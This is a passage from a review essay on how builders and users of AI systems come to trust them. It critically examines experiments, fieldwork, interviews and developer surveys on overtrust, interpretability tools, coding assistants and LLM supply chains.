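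Ehsan and colleagues could not randomly assign people to have studied AI, and their students may have differed from the online workers in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. Presumably few of the students had ever been responsible for releasing an AI system. The researchers chose students deliberately, to see what habits an AI education forms. In this study, that education gave people a new reason to be impressed by output they couldn't interpret.

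### Data scientists and faulty data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well working data scientists use tools for examining models. The researchers trained models on public data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and built in six problems that data scientists had described in interviews. Eleven employees of a large technology company then examined a model with one of two tools. Six used a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that a user can plot the effect of age, for example, by itself. The other five used SHAP, which is applied to a finished model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

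One of the problems concerned missing values. Data scientists often fill a gap with the average, so Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that 38-year-olds tend to have high incomes. The triage software made a similar mistake when it filled in normal temperatures, but the data scientists had a chart showing a spike at age 38. Four of the eleven data scientists questioned it. Another noticed the spike and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

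Another participant ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. A careful engineer should run such a check, but this test was bound to agree because it used the same altered ages.

The participants did even worse on the other data problems. Only one noticed that the data contained three names for the same kind of federal job. Three noticed that education appeared twice in different forms, and three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours. Including the altered ages, the eleven participants noticed a data problem in 11 of 44 possible cases. Kaur and colleagues report a better average, 2.5 of the six problems per person, partly because two of their questions gave more of a hint. One was whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. They also marked generously, counting any sign of confusion or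 suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, and assumed someone else had checked them. Two others distrusted the tools. One of these two stopped relying on SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores, an example of disuse by a professional model builder.

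Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience of machine learning. Half saw the tools' real charts. The other half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not. With roughly 50 people for each combination of tool and chart, the survey could have missed a small effect, though reversing a chart should ideally have a large one.

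For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score on its axis measured, and around half misunderstood it completely.

The survey suggests that experience may help, since people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. But the relationship was weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and there were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no problems in the false charts.

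This is compatible with what Ehsan and colleagues found. Students in an AI course learn how models work, but perhaps people become more cautious only after years of practice have also shown them how models fail. Neither experiment tested that explanation. A real team would also have known more about its data than Kaur's participants did, and would have had more to lose. An engineer who had filled in the missing ages herself might recognise the spike at once, though a colleague who inherited the data would not have that advantage.

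### Why researchers seldom test builders like users

Experiments on end users can control what people see much more tightly. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) used a typical design in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They analysed responses from 364 people recruited online, who played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images, each with an AI system's verdict. In most groups exactly one verdict was wrong, and it was always a false alarm.

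The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last, at a random point or not at all. They did this in two settings, which made 16 groups. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. It fell to 2.72 when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

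It makes sense to trust a system less after a costly mistake. When the mistake happens shouldn't matter unless there is reason to think the system has changed, and Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to *recency bias*, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. Their evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The significant comparisons they list also don't include the most direct test of timing, which is between a serious mistake at the start and the same mistake at the end.

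This design would be hard to use on builders. The participants knew nothing about the system except its 14 verdicts, so the researchers controlled nearly all their evidence. A builder would already have months of other evidence and would ask for more, such as the test set. Researchers also can't easily randomize who has spent a year developing the system, as they can randomize who sees the mistake last. Paying all 390 people who responded $12 an hour for the 14-minute study would have cost about $1,100, which would buy very little of a group of engineers' time.

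A rating from 1 to 5 would also show little about what a builder would test, omit or release. A better experiment would give teams the same test results in different orders and ask each team whether it would release the system. If builders share the bias that Freel and colleagues suspect, good results in the final week of testing, usually the week before the release meeting, would reassure them too much.

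### Confidence in code and in speed

Programming makes it easier to compare confidence with results, because researchers can examine the code and time the work. The programmers in these experiments were users of an AI tool, but they also built software with it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a message, and let some of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Among them, those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as an example of the danger of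 overtrust.

The assistant is now obsolete, so the experiment doesn't show how secure AI-written code is today. The error in judgement is still relevant. If a tool leads developers to write worse code and feel more confident in it, asking them whether their code needs a security review will direct reviewers to the wrong code.

METR (2026), a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI models, has run two randomised trials of how AI affects developers' speed. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

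In other words, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developers would have guessed 48. Economists and machine learning researchers whom METR asked for predictions expected even larger savings than the developers did, so vanity probably doesn't fully explain the error. Part of the difficulty is that nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, so developers can time their work with AI but have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Seeing an assistant produce a page of code in seconds may lead them to overestimate that time.

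The first trial covered only a few developers, who knew their projects well and used the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, and this trial eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

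METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving across all ten is 22%, but if she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure 5%.

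The study had other problems. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

METR believes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI would have saved the most time on the tasks developers held back. The first trial gave reason to doubt developers' estimates of how much time AI saves. They may still be able to tell which tasks AI will help with most, even if they misjudge by how much. METR also warns that the large speed-ups some developers report can be unreliable.

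If the 18% estimate for the returning developers is about right, their earlier belief in a 20% saving was badly wrong in the spring of 2025 but nearly right a few months later. The tools had improved, but that is no evidence that the developers had become better at judging them. In Baltes and colleagues' terms, their trust may have become well-grounded without becoming justified.

### How trust changes with use

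Developers' trust might improve as they see a tool succeed and fail. Shah and colleagues followed 71 students at the University of California, San Diego, most of them close to graduating. In the spring of 2025, the students attended a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They then had ten days to use Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a Python code editor with about 23,500 lines of code in 128 files. They answered the same six questions about trust before the lecture, after it and at the end of the project.

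| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14* |
| I know what it will do next because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58* | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure that it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
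| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89* | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

\* Significant change from the previous survey.

Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, but only three of the twelve changes between surveys were statistically significant. None of the three was in responses to the two statements most directly about trust. When students were asked directly whether their trust had changed, 49% reported that it had risen during the lecture and 17% that it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall.

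The biggest change was in the students' agreement that they could predict Copilot well. It rose by a full point during an 80-minute lecture that included about ten minutes on how language models work. One would expect something like this from Lee and See's account of process and performance. But the researchers did not test the students' predictions of Copilot's output, so the students may have learned to anticipate its mistakes or may only have felt that they could.

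The project seems to have taught the students to trust Copilot for some tasks and not others, which Lee and See called specific trust. By the end, 37% mentioned that Copilot needed a competent programmer for the parts it couldn't manage. One student gave it the whole code base and still had to find the right file by hand. The average scores don't show this, since a student who now trusts Copilot more to write a function and less to find the right file may give the same overall rating as before.

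The students also drew different conclusions from the same tool. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. Both groups could have been right about the code they saw. The researchers did not compare each student's trust with how often Copilot's code was correct for that student, so we can't tell whose trust was better calibrated. No group did the project without the lecture, so it is also hard to separate the effect of using Copilot from that of the teaching.

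### Do people overrate what they made themselves?

None of these participants judged an AI system they had built, but psychologists have studied whether people overvalue simpler things they made. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some people assemble plain IKEA storage boxes and others inspect identical boxes already assembled. Everyone was then invited to bid real money for the boxes. Those who had assembled a box bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents.

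In a second experiment, beginners folded origami cranes and frogs. They bid an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid only 5 cents for it and 27 cents for origami made by experts. The beginners therefore valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work. They also expected other people to value it as they did.

The effect depended on people finishing what they built. In another experiment with storage boxes, people who had completed a box bid $1.46 on average, while those who had to stop before the last two steps bid 59 cents. The effect also disappeared when participants built something and then took it apart. If the same holds for software, builders might overrate a model most when they have just finished it, which is also when they have to decide whether it is ready.

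The experiments give a reason to suspect that builders overrate their own models, but they don't show that builders do. People who bid more for a box they built may not believe it is stronger, and an engineer might likewise be proud of a model and still have an accurate idea of how often it fails. She also has test scores, which the origami folders didn't, and she knows things about her model that a stranger would miss, including its weak points.

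None of the experiments described above tested people on AI models they had built themselves, so none settles the question. Ehsan's students watched robots that the researchers had designed, and Kaur's data scientists received a model that was already trained. Perry's programmers came closest because they judged the security of code they had just written, but Perry and colleagues compared programmers with and without an assistant. To detect an IKEA effect, the researchers would have had to compare each programmer's opinion of her own code with her opinion of somebody else's.

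A simple experiment could test directly whether people overrate the models they build. Forty data scientists could each train a model on the same data, then swap models, code and notes with a partner. Each would predict both models' failure rates on new cases, and the researchers would then measure those rates. Suppose both models fail 8% of the time, and each data scientist predicts 4% for her own and 7% for her partner's. That would be evidence that people overrate their own models. If instead the builders' predictions were more accurate than their partners', their inside knowledge would have outweighed any fondness for their own work. A hospital or laboratory could collect the same evidence on real projects by having the lead engineer and an uninvolved colleague each record a predicted failure rate before the final tests.

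## Interviews and observation inside organisations

Builders become confident in a model over months, partly through meetings with managers and analysts who want different things from it. Researchers study this by interviewing builders or by *fieldwork*, which means joining a team and observing its work. In experiments, by contrast, participants usually judge a system alone, with no colleague or customer waiting for the answer.

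Both methods are good at uncovering reasons and routines. An interviewer can ask an engineer why she accepted a test result, and an observer may notice that nobody in a meeting asked about the failures. Neither method shows how common a belief is. If five of seven engineers say they trust a model after testing it, the share of all engineers who would agree could be from about 29% to 96%, even if the seven were a random sample. Such samples are rarely random, because researchers tend to recruit through friends and professional contacts. Interviews also can't show whether trust was justified unless someone measures how well the system worked, and most of these researchers did not.

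### A model that was wrong most of the time

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) draws on the most detailed fieldwork. Passi worked from June to November 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which the paper calls DeepNetwork. He and Jackson conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, business analysts and executives, and took over 400 pages of notes. Passi's job let him hear ordinary technical conversations, but it made some people guarded. Business staff who saw him as one of the data scientists made polite remarks such as "your team did its best", and he had to remind them that he was also doing research.

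One project was for a subsidiary that managed customer relations for clinics, vets and car businesses. It wanted to predict which of its own customers were about to cancel. Two data scientists each built a model, and they measured accuracy as the share of flagged customers who cancelled. One model scored about 20% and the other about 30%. The director of data science was disappointed with both.

The team's opinion of the models improved even though the scores never did. The data scientists argued that nobody could expect a high score, because customers cancel for reasons no dataset contains, such as an order from the boss. Their project manager added that business staff misread accuracy figures anyway. The team also came to feel that 30% was better than nothing.

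The first argument is reasonable, but the last one should compare the model with phoning customers at random, which would also have reached some who were about to leave. A model whose warnings are right 30% of the time is six times better than chance if 5% of customers cancel, but only 1.2 times better if 25% do. Passi and Jackson do not give the cancellation rate, so readers cannot tell how useful the model was.

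The team also began ranking customers by their probability of leaving, instead of labelling each one as likely or unlikely to leave. The director explained that this would "deemphasize the 30%". A ranked list is more useful to staff who have time to call only fifty people, but it also made the error rate harder to see.

Passi and Jackson saw a similar pattern in other projects. Staff analysed disappointing figures and put them in context, but often accepted good figures at face value. This habit can produce overtrust without anyone being dishonest. A team that investigates only low scores will probably find a programming mistake that lowers a model's score, but is likely to miss one that raises it.

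### Familiar results as evidence

Within minutes of seeing the predictions, the subsidiary's two business analysts called them useful. Nobody at the meeting looked at any individual customer's account, and the models' performance figures came up once in an hour. The analysts relied on a list of the factors that most influenced the predictions, such as whether a customer had switched on email. When the director asked whether the results matched their intuition, one of them replied, "Definitely!"

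The other analyst noticed that a factor his company considered important was not in the top ten. The project manager suggested that it might have become less important because the company was already acting on it. He could have been right, because if staff phone every customer who stops logging in, and the calls work, failing to log in will no longer predict a cancellation. But once the meeting had accepted this explanation, finding a familiar factor on the list could raise the analysts' trust in the models, while finding one missing could hardly lower it.

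In another project, business staff rejected a model because its results completely matched what they already knew and gave them "no new information". They may have been too harsh, since a model that reproduces expert judgement could still save the experts time.

The two sides also wanted different things from the cancellation model. The subsidiary's chief technology officer wanted a list of everyone who might leave, even if it included many false alarms. He said he would be delighted if the 2,700 customers his staff contacted each month included all 500 who were about to cancel. The data scientists had tuned their models to avoid flagging customers who were happy to stay. A model that flagged only ten customers, all of whom left, would meet their standard perfectly but miss 490 of the 500 customers he wanted to find. If both sides had said they trusted the model, they would have been trusting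 it to do different jobs.

The analysts agreed to a pilot to see whether the predictions reduced cancellations. Passi and Jackson's account ends there, so it doesn't show whether the analysts' trust was justified.

### "Implicit trust" and a refused pilot

The second project was for a subsidiary that helped people with poor credit get car loans. It sold applicants' details to dealers and lenders, and wanted to predict which applicants they would approve. Max (a pseudonym), who had also worked on the cancellation project, noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He thought people with such incomes would not need these loans, so he planned to correct the data. "Don't fix anything, please!" the director said. He and another executive explained that someone with a good salary may also have large debts or a past bankruptcy.

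Most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested overlooked data that was wrong. Max made the opposite error by suspecting data that was probably right, and people who knew the loan business stopped him from correcting it. A validator who knew only statistics might have approved the correction.

Credit scores caused more trouble. Only about 100,000 of roughly a million applicants had one, and it was given only as a range, with different suppliers using different ranges. The business analysts believed that applicants with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan, so the team simplified the task to predicting whose score was above 500. Many applicants were in the range from 476 to 525, so nobody could tell whether their scores were above 500. Max tried several ways of handling these applicants, but each made his model less accurate, so he finally deleted them all from the data.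 Of the remaining applicants whom the model placed above 500, 76% actually had scores above 500.

Max acknowledged that this was imperfect. The 76% score left out borderline applicants, who would keep applying after the model was in use. The company couldn't set them aside then, because it had no credit score for most applicants. Passi and Jackson found that DeepNetwork put much effort into documenting code but recorded choices about data less thoroughly. A validator who received only the 76% score would have had no reason to ask whether any applicants had been left out.

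The business team disliked the score and didn't understand where it came from. Its project manager said the data scientists had shown a few slides and in effect asked, "do you like these numbers?" Max had used a neural network, a type of model whose individual decisions are hard to trace. His explanation of the formulas overwhelmed his audience. He thought knowing how the model reached its decisions was "not that important". He argued that a child learns to answer a greeting and nobody asks why.

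The director said he could explain how the algorithm worked in general, along with its strengths and weaknesses, but not why the model had given one customer 0.9 and another 0.84, which was what business staff usually wanted to know. He proposed "implicit trust with explicit verification" instead. The business team would accept for the moment that the model worked, a pilot would test it on real lenders, and he would readily admit it if the model failed.

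The offer was sensible, because a pilot would have shown how the model handled borderline applicants, which no explanation of neural networks could have done. But the business team didn't trust the model enough to try it, and Max went back to work. The director, whom the paper calls Martin, needed the team to have some trust in the model before they could begin to verify it, and he had given them little reason to.

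In one project, business staff agreed to pilot a model whose warnings were wrong 70% of the time, because it came with a list of familiar factors. In the other, a different group refused to pilot a model that was right 76% of the time, because it had no such list. The scores are not directly comparable, since predicting cancellations may be much harder than predicting credit scores. Still, a recognisable explanation seems to have mattered more than the scores. This is a risky way to choose models, because plausible explanations easily impressed participants in the experiments.

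People at DeepNetwork also judged results by who produced them. Data scientists trusted a dataset more if it came from a business analyst than from a data engineer, and business teams trusted senior staff. Relying on reputation saves time, and reputation often reflects real skill. But it can also lead people to miss a senior colleague's mistake because they ask fewer questions than they would of a junior one.

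In *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (2021), Widder and colleagues described ten weeks of fieldwork at NASA with engineers who used an automated tool to write control software for missions. Besides the tool's output, its transparency, its ease of use, the social setting and the organisation's processes all influenced the engineers' trust. The researchers therefore suggested that an engineer trusts her collaboration with the tool, not the tool alone. On this view, an engineer could reasonably trust the same tool less after moving to a team that doesn't review code.

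### What builders think other people trust

Builders also act on beliefs about other people's trust. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people who had been the subject of an AI-assisted decision. The practitioners each worked for a different company and included researchers, managers and two chief executives. Of the decision subjects, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service. None of the seven had dealt with the practitioners' systems.

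The interviewers mainly asked the practitioners how they got others to trust their AI, so the answers are better evidence of how builders think trust works than of how much they trust their own products.

Both groups said that trust requires having something to lose and expecting to benefit, which is close to researchers' definitions. Four practitioners and one of the people subject to decisions added that the task must be complex, because someone who can easily check an answer doesn't need to trust it. Both groups thought trust in a system depends heavily on trust in the people behind it. Most of those who discussed certification thought it would help, although several of the people subject to decisions said this would depend on who issued the certificate. One person in each group doubted that certification would achieve much.

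They disagreed on what else would help.

| | AI practitioners | People subject to AI-assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Explaining a recommendation** | Divided; some thought it helps people judge quality, others that explanations are unnecessary or too complex | Too complex, and of little use to people without time to study it |
| **Openness about how the team built the system** | Important to three of the seven | Nobody connected it with trust |
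| **Education** | The public should understand AI in general | General lessons don't explain a particular system or what to do about it |
| **Interaction with the system** | A way to explore it and ask for more explanation | A way to challenge a decision |

The practitioners mostly wanted people to understand the system, while the people subject to it wanted to be able to change the result. An honest account of the training data is useful to a hospital buying a triage model, but does little for a patient who thinks the model has put her too far down the queue.

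One practitioner said that as long as people use a system and there are few complaints, the team can consider trust unbroken. Another pointed out that people sometimes follow an AI recommendation because they have no other option, which makes use weak evidence of trust. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence. Rejected job applicants, for example, often don't know that an AI system was involved, so they can't complain about it. A builder who takes their silence as approval may become more confident in the system without good reason.

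Vereschak and colleagues studied only fourteen people, which was enough to find disagreements but not to measure how common they are. Four of the seven people subject to decisions also had backgrounds in computing or engineering, and people without that background might have answered differently.

### Designers, engineers and self-driving cars

Builders also differ in what evidence they want before they trust a system. Larsson and Jönelid (2023), in *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI*, interviewed three designers and three engineers about autonomous cars. The engineers were inclined to trust a car once it had passed the relevant tests. The designers wanted to see many people use it first, and one suggested about a year on the road. Some designers would trust a car sooner if it came from an established manufacturer such as Volvo.

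Tests can miss the conditions in which a self-driving car fails, and wide use provides evidence only after people have begun riding in the car. A manufacturer's good reputation is even weaker evidence, because it comes mostly from cars with human drivers.

The two groups also disagreed about what passengers should know. One engineer said that an autonomous car needs certification but that "the end user does not need to know how it works". The designers thought openness towards the user was among the most important ways to build trust. Both groups said safety was very important, though a car engineer would be unlikely to tell an interviewer otherwise.

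This evidence is thin. The work is a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, based on six interviews that averaged 28 minutes. Most of the participants were academics, and one of the "designers" specialised in digital change in rural areas. Larsson and Jönelid sorted people into the two groups themselves. Some of their questions were about willingness to ride in such a car, which concerns trust as a passenger. The thesis suggests asking members of a real team what evidence each is waiting for, but it does not show how engineers or designers in general would answer.

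### Trust along a supply chain

People at DeepNetwork who doubted a model could talk to the person who had built it, but teams that build on large language models usually can't. Suppose the hospital's triage team wants software that reads the nurses' notes. One company trains a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that others build on. A second company *fine-tunes* it, or trains it further, on medical text, and a third sells the result as an online service. The triage engineers can test the service, but they can't inspect the original training data or repeat the first company's tests.

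For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people in 12 organisations along such chains. The interviewees included engineers, product managers, lawyers, customers in banking and insurance, and some end users. A company in these chains is often both a builder and a user, because it buys one component and sells another.

Many interviewees relied on something other than evidence about the model. An engineer at a customer organisation said they would not have been comfortable with a provider's language models without years of good experience with its earlier software. Such experience shows that the provider answers calls and fixes faults, but not much about how often a new kind of product invents facts. Five product managers felt reassured because other organisations used or trusted the service. If those organisations had reasoned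 the same way, the service could have many customers but very few who had checked it.

Other interviewees relied on documents. A consultant at one provider said that a white paper on how the company had developed its model helped to convince customers. A white paper is a better basis for trust than a good reputation because customers can at least question its claims, although the seller chose what to include. A product manager at a customer organisation said that long familiarity had led to something like blind trust in the provider, and wondered whether the policy should be "trust but verify".

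Providers also trusted customers. One provider let customers try unfinished services early. A member of its support staff said that either the provider or the customer should explain the service's limits to the testers. The sessions left no time for this, so the provider trusted the customer to do it. On another team, a product manager described a tendency to assume that a risk was "someone else's problem down the line", so sometimes nobody dealt with it.

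Everyone in such a chain can have a decent reason to trust a neighbour even if nobody has checked the component. Balayn and colleagues note that a chain may include more than five organisations and at least twenty people, too many for anyone to assess. They propose that organisations examine their close neighbours carefully and accept more distant ones "blindly", trusting the close neighbours to have judged them well. This is practical, but it depends on every organisation checking its supplier properly. If each of five organisations has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 59%.

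Updates make the problem worse. According to one AI researcher, some product managers and customers didn't know that the components kept changing, so they did not reconsider their trust after an update. Three developers who knew about the changes said that they always distrusted the service. Their distrust seems reasonable, because if a supplier can replace the model at any time, the triage team's test results may not apply to the current model.

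Some people relied on systems or employers they did not trust. Thirteen employees of providers distrusted their employer because they thought its language-model services lacked ethics. They stayed because they did not want to lose their jobs, which also limits how far they can press their concerns. An AI governance officer wanted their company to do more than the law required, but understood the pressure to release products quickly and called it "survival for the company". Six employees said a provider might release a service because it trusted the expected profit more than the service itself.

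Balayn and colleagues avoided asking about trust unless the interviewee raised it. They asked about daily work and then searched the transcripts for signs of trust, partly using Mayer and colleagues' categories of ability, benevolence and integrity. This made leading questions less likely, but it means some of the trust they report is their own interpretation. Two providers supplied 48 of the 71 interviewees, and three of the five researchers worked at ServiceNow, a company that sells such services. The sample had no developers of foundation models, so the study shows how companies come to trust a model they bought, but not how the company that trained it decided it was ready.

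### Safety-critical work and the rest

Organisations might be expected to trust AI on different terms depending on how serious a failure would be for them. In March and April 2026, three research teams interviewed 18 senior practitioners who were introducing generative AI into software development or building it into products. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, class six of them as working in safety-critical or regulated fields: telecoms, defence surveillance, underwater vehicles, driver assistance, retail banking and renewable energy. Of the other twelve, eight worked in business software and services, three in the public sector and one on software that schedules airline crews.

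Two of the people in safety-critical work described what a system must achieve before anyone depends on it. A software architect for driver assistance aimed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car, so the architect's confidence has to come largely from the design. A consultant on underwater vehicles had a customer who wanted a craft that would run itself at the press of a button. The consultant saw this as a project to break into 250 parts that engineers could test.

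Some practitioners outside that group described AI already in daily use. At the crew-scheduling company, AI generated 22% of the code in the live product. A senior practitioner at a software-services firm called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needed constant checking. In a national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the rules for it.

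Safety-critical organisations may verify AI systems before adopting them while others adopt first, but these examples can't establish that. A failure target for a car and the share of code that AI writes measure different things, and the driver-assistance architect's colleagues may use AI to write code too. The grouping is also rough, since retail banking counts as regulated while payments and insurance appear under business services.

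The Swedish team conducted five of the six interviews in safety-critical or regulated work, and the American team conducted seven of the eight in business software. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that the teams used their shared list of questions differently, so some of the contrast between the two groups of interviewees may come from the interviewers.

Two of the researchers had earlier proposed five levels that organisations climb as they adopt AI. The interviews persuaded them that a single ladder leaves out too much, and that a higher level isn't always better. Their new model has eight separate scales, including how much authority an organisation gives to AI, how it checks the AI's work, how well the surrounding design limits the effects of mistakes, and whether staff will keep the skills to supervise. Bosch and colleagues suggest that problems arise when the authority given to AI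 doesn't match the organisation's position on the other scales. Giving AI too much authority for the checks in place is dangerous, while giving it too little creates needless friction.

The hospital's lead engineer made one mistake by trusting the model and another by distrusting it. Bosch and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test. Testing it would require records of what went wrong in each organisation, as well as its managers' account of how they work.

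## What developers say in surveys and what they do in practice

Surveys reach thousands of people, so they can measure how common an attitude is better than interviews can, provided the respondents resemble developers in general. But surveys record only what people say, and logs of what developers accept, approve and review often differ from those answers. Nearly all of these developers use the coding tools rather than build them.

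### The Stack Overflow series

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large annual survey of developers. From 2023 to 2025 it asked how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output. Tech.co's *Survey* reported that trust fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

| Survey | Trust the accuracy of AI output | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 42% | 27% |
| **2024** | 43% | 31% |
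| **2025** | 33% | 46% |
| **2026** | Different question | Different question |

Strong trust was rare throughout. In Stack Overflow's survey (2025), 3.1% of respondents highly trusted AI output and 19.6% highly distrusted it. The four published answers add up to 78%, so about a fifth of respondents presumably neither trusted nor distrusted it.

Some news reports put trust in 2025 at 29% instead of 33%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) shows that both figures come from Stack Overflow, which used 29% in its written analysis and 33% on its results page. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted only people who answered "somewhat trust". They made up 29.6% in 2025, or 29% with the decimal dropped. The analysis also gave 40% as the earlier level of trust, which is about the 2024 figure of 43% minus the people who highly trusted AI. If this is right, 33% is the better summary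 because it includes the people who trust AI most.

The trust question changed in the 2026 survey. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Neither number continues the earlier series, so the 6.6% does not show that strong trust doubled from 3.1% in 2025 or that trust collapsed from 33%. The new question is more informative than the old one because it covers when people trust AI as well as how much.

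Respondents to all these surveys selected themselves. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns. With 33,244 answers to the trust question in 2025, random error would be about half a percentage point, but self-selection could cause a much bigger error.

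Stack Overflow's survey could show a fall in trust even if no developer changed their mind, because those who trust AI may be more likely to leave the site. For example, if 43 of 100 visitors trust AI and 15 of those 43 switch to a chatbot over the next year, 28 of the remaining 85 trust AI. That is 33%, a fall of ten points. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but chatbots do compete with Stack Overflow for the same questions, and the number of survey responses fell from more than 65,000 in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026.

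Comparing groups within a single year avoids the problem of a changing audience, though respondents still choose whether to take part. In 2025, 31% of developers with more than ten years' experience trusted AI output, compared with 34% of those with one to five years and 37% of people learning to code. Experienced developers were the most cautious group, as Stack Overflow said, but the gap is small. Kaur and colleagues found a similarly weak link between experience and caution among people who had worked with machine learning.

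Trust varied more with how often people used AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Either way, about half of daily users did not say they trusted its accuracy.

Part of the reason may be that developers choose which tasks to give AI. Among 2025 respondents who marked at least one task for which they didn't plan to use AI, 76% marked deployment and monitoring and 59% marked committing and reviewing code, but only 29% marked writing code. Stack Overflow's commentary presents the 76% as a share of developers in general, which is too high because the calculation excludes respondents who ruled out no tasks.

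### How a survey gets to 96%

In January 2026, Sonar published a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. In it, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). Sonar sells a platform for checking code quality, so it benefits if managers conclude that developers need help checking code.

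The word "fully" accounts for much of the 96%. A sensible engineer doesn't fully trust any code, including her own, and Sonar's figures include no comparison with human-written code. *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article about the survey on the Japanese technology site @IT, omits "fully" from its headline and its first mention of the 96%, but includes it further down.

Sonar's result is consistent with Stack Overflow's. If 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code, 4% do, which is close to the 3.1% who highly trusted AI output in Stack Overflow's survey. Stack Overflow could report that a third of developers trust AI because it included those with less than high trust, while Sonar could report that almost none do because it counted only full trust.

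More worryingly, at least 48% of the developers neither fully trusted AI code nor always checked it, since 96% did not fully trust it and 52% did not always check it. Some of them may check nearly every time and skip only trivial changes, and the survey doesn't distinguish them from people who rarely check. But 58% of all the developers surveyed used AI for services their organisation considered critical.

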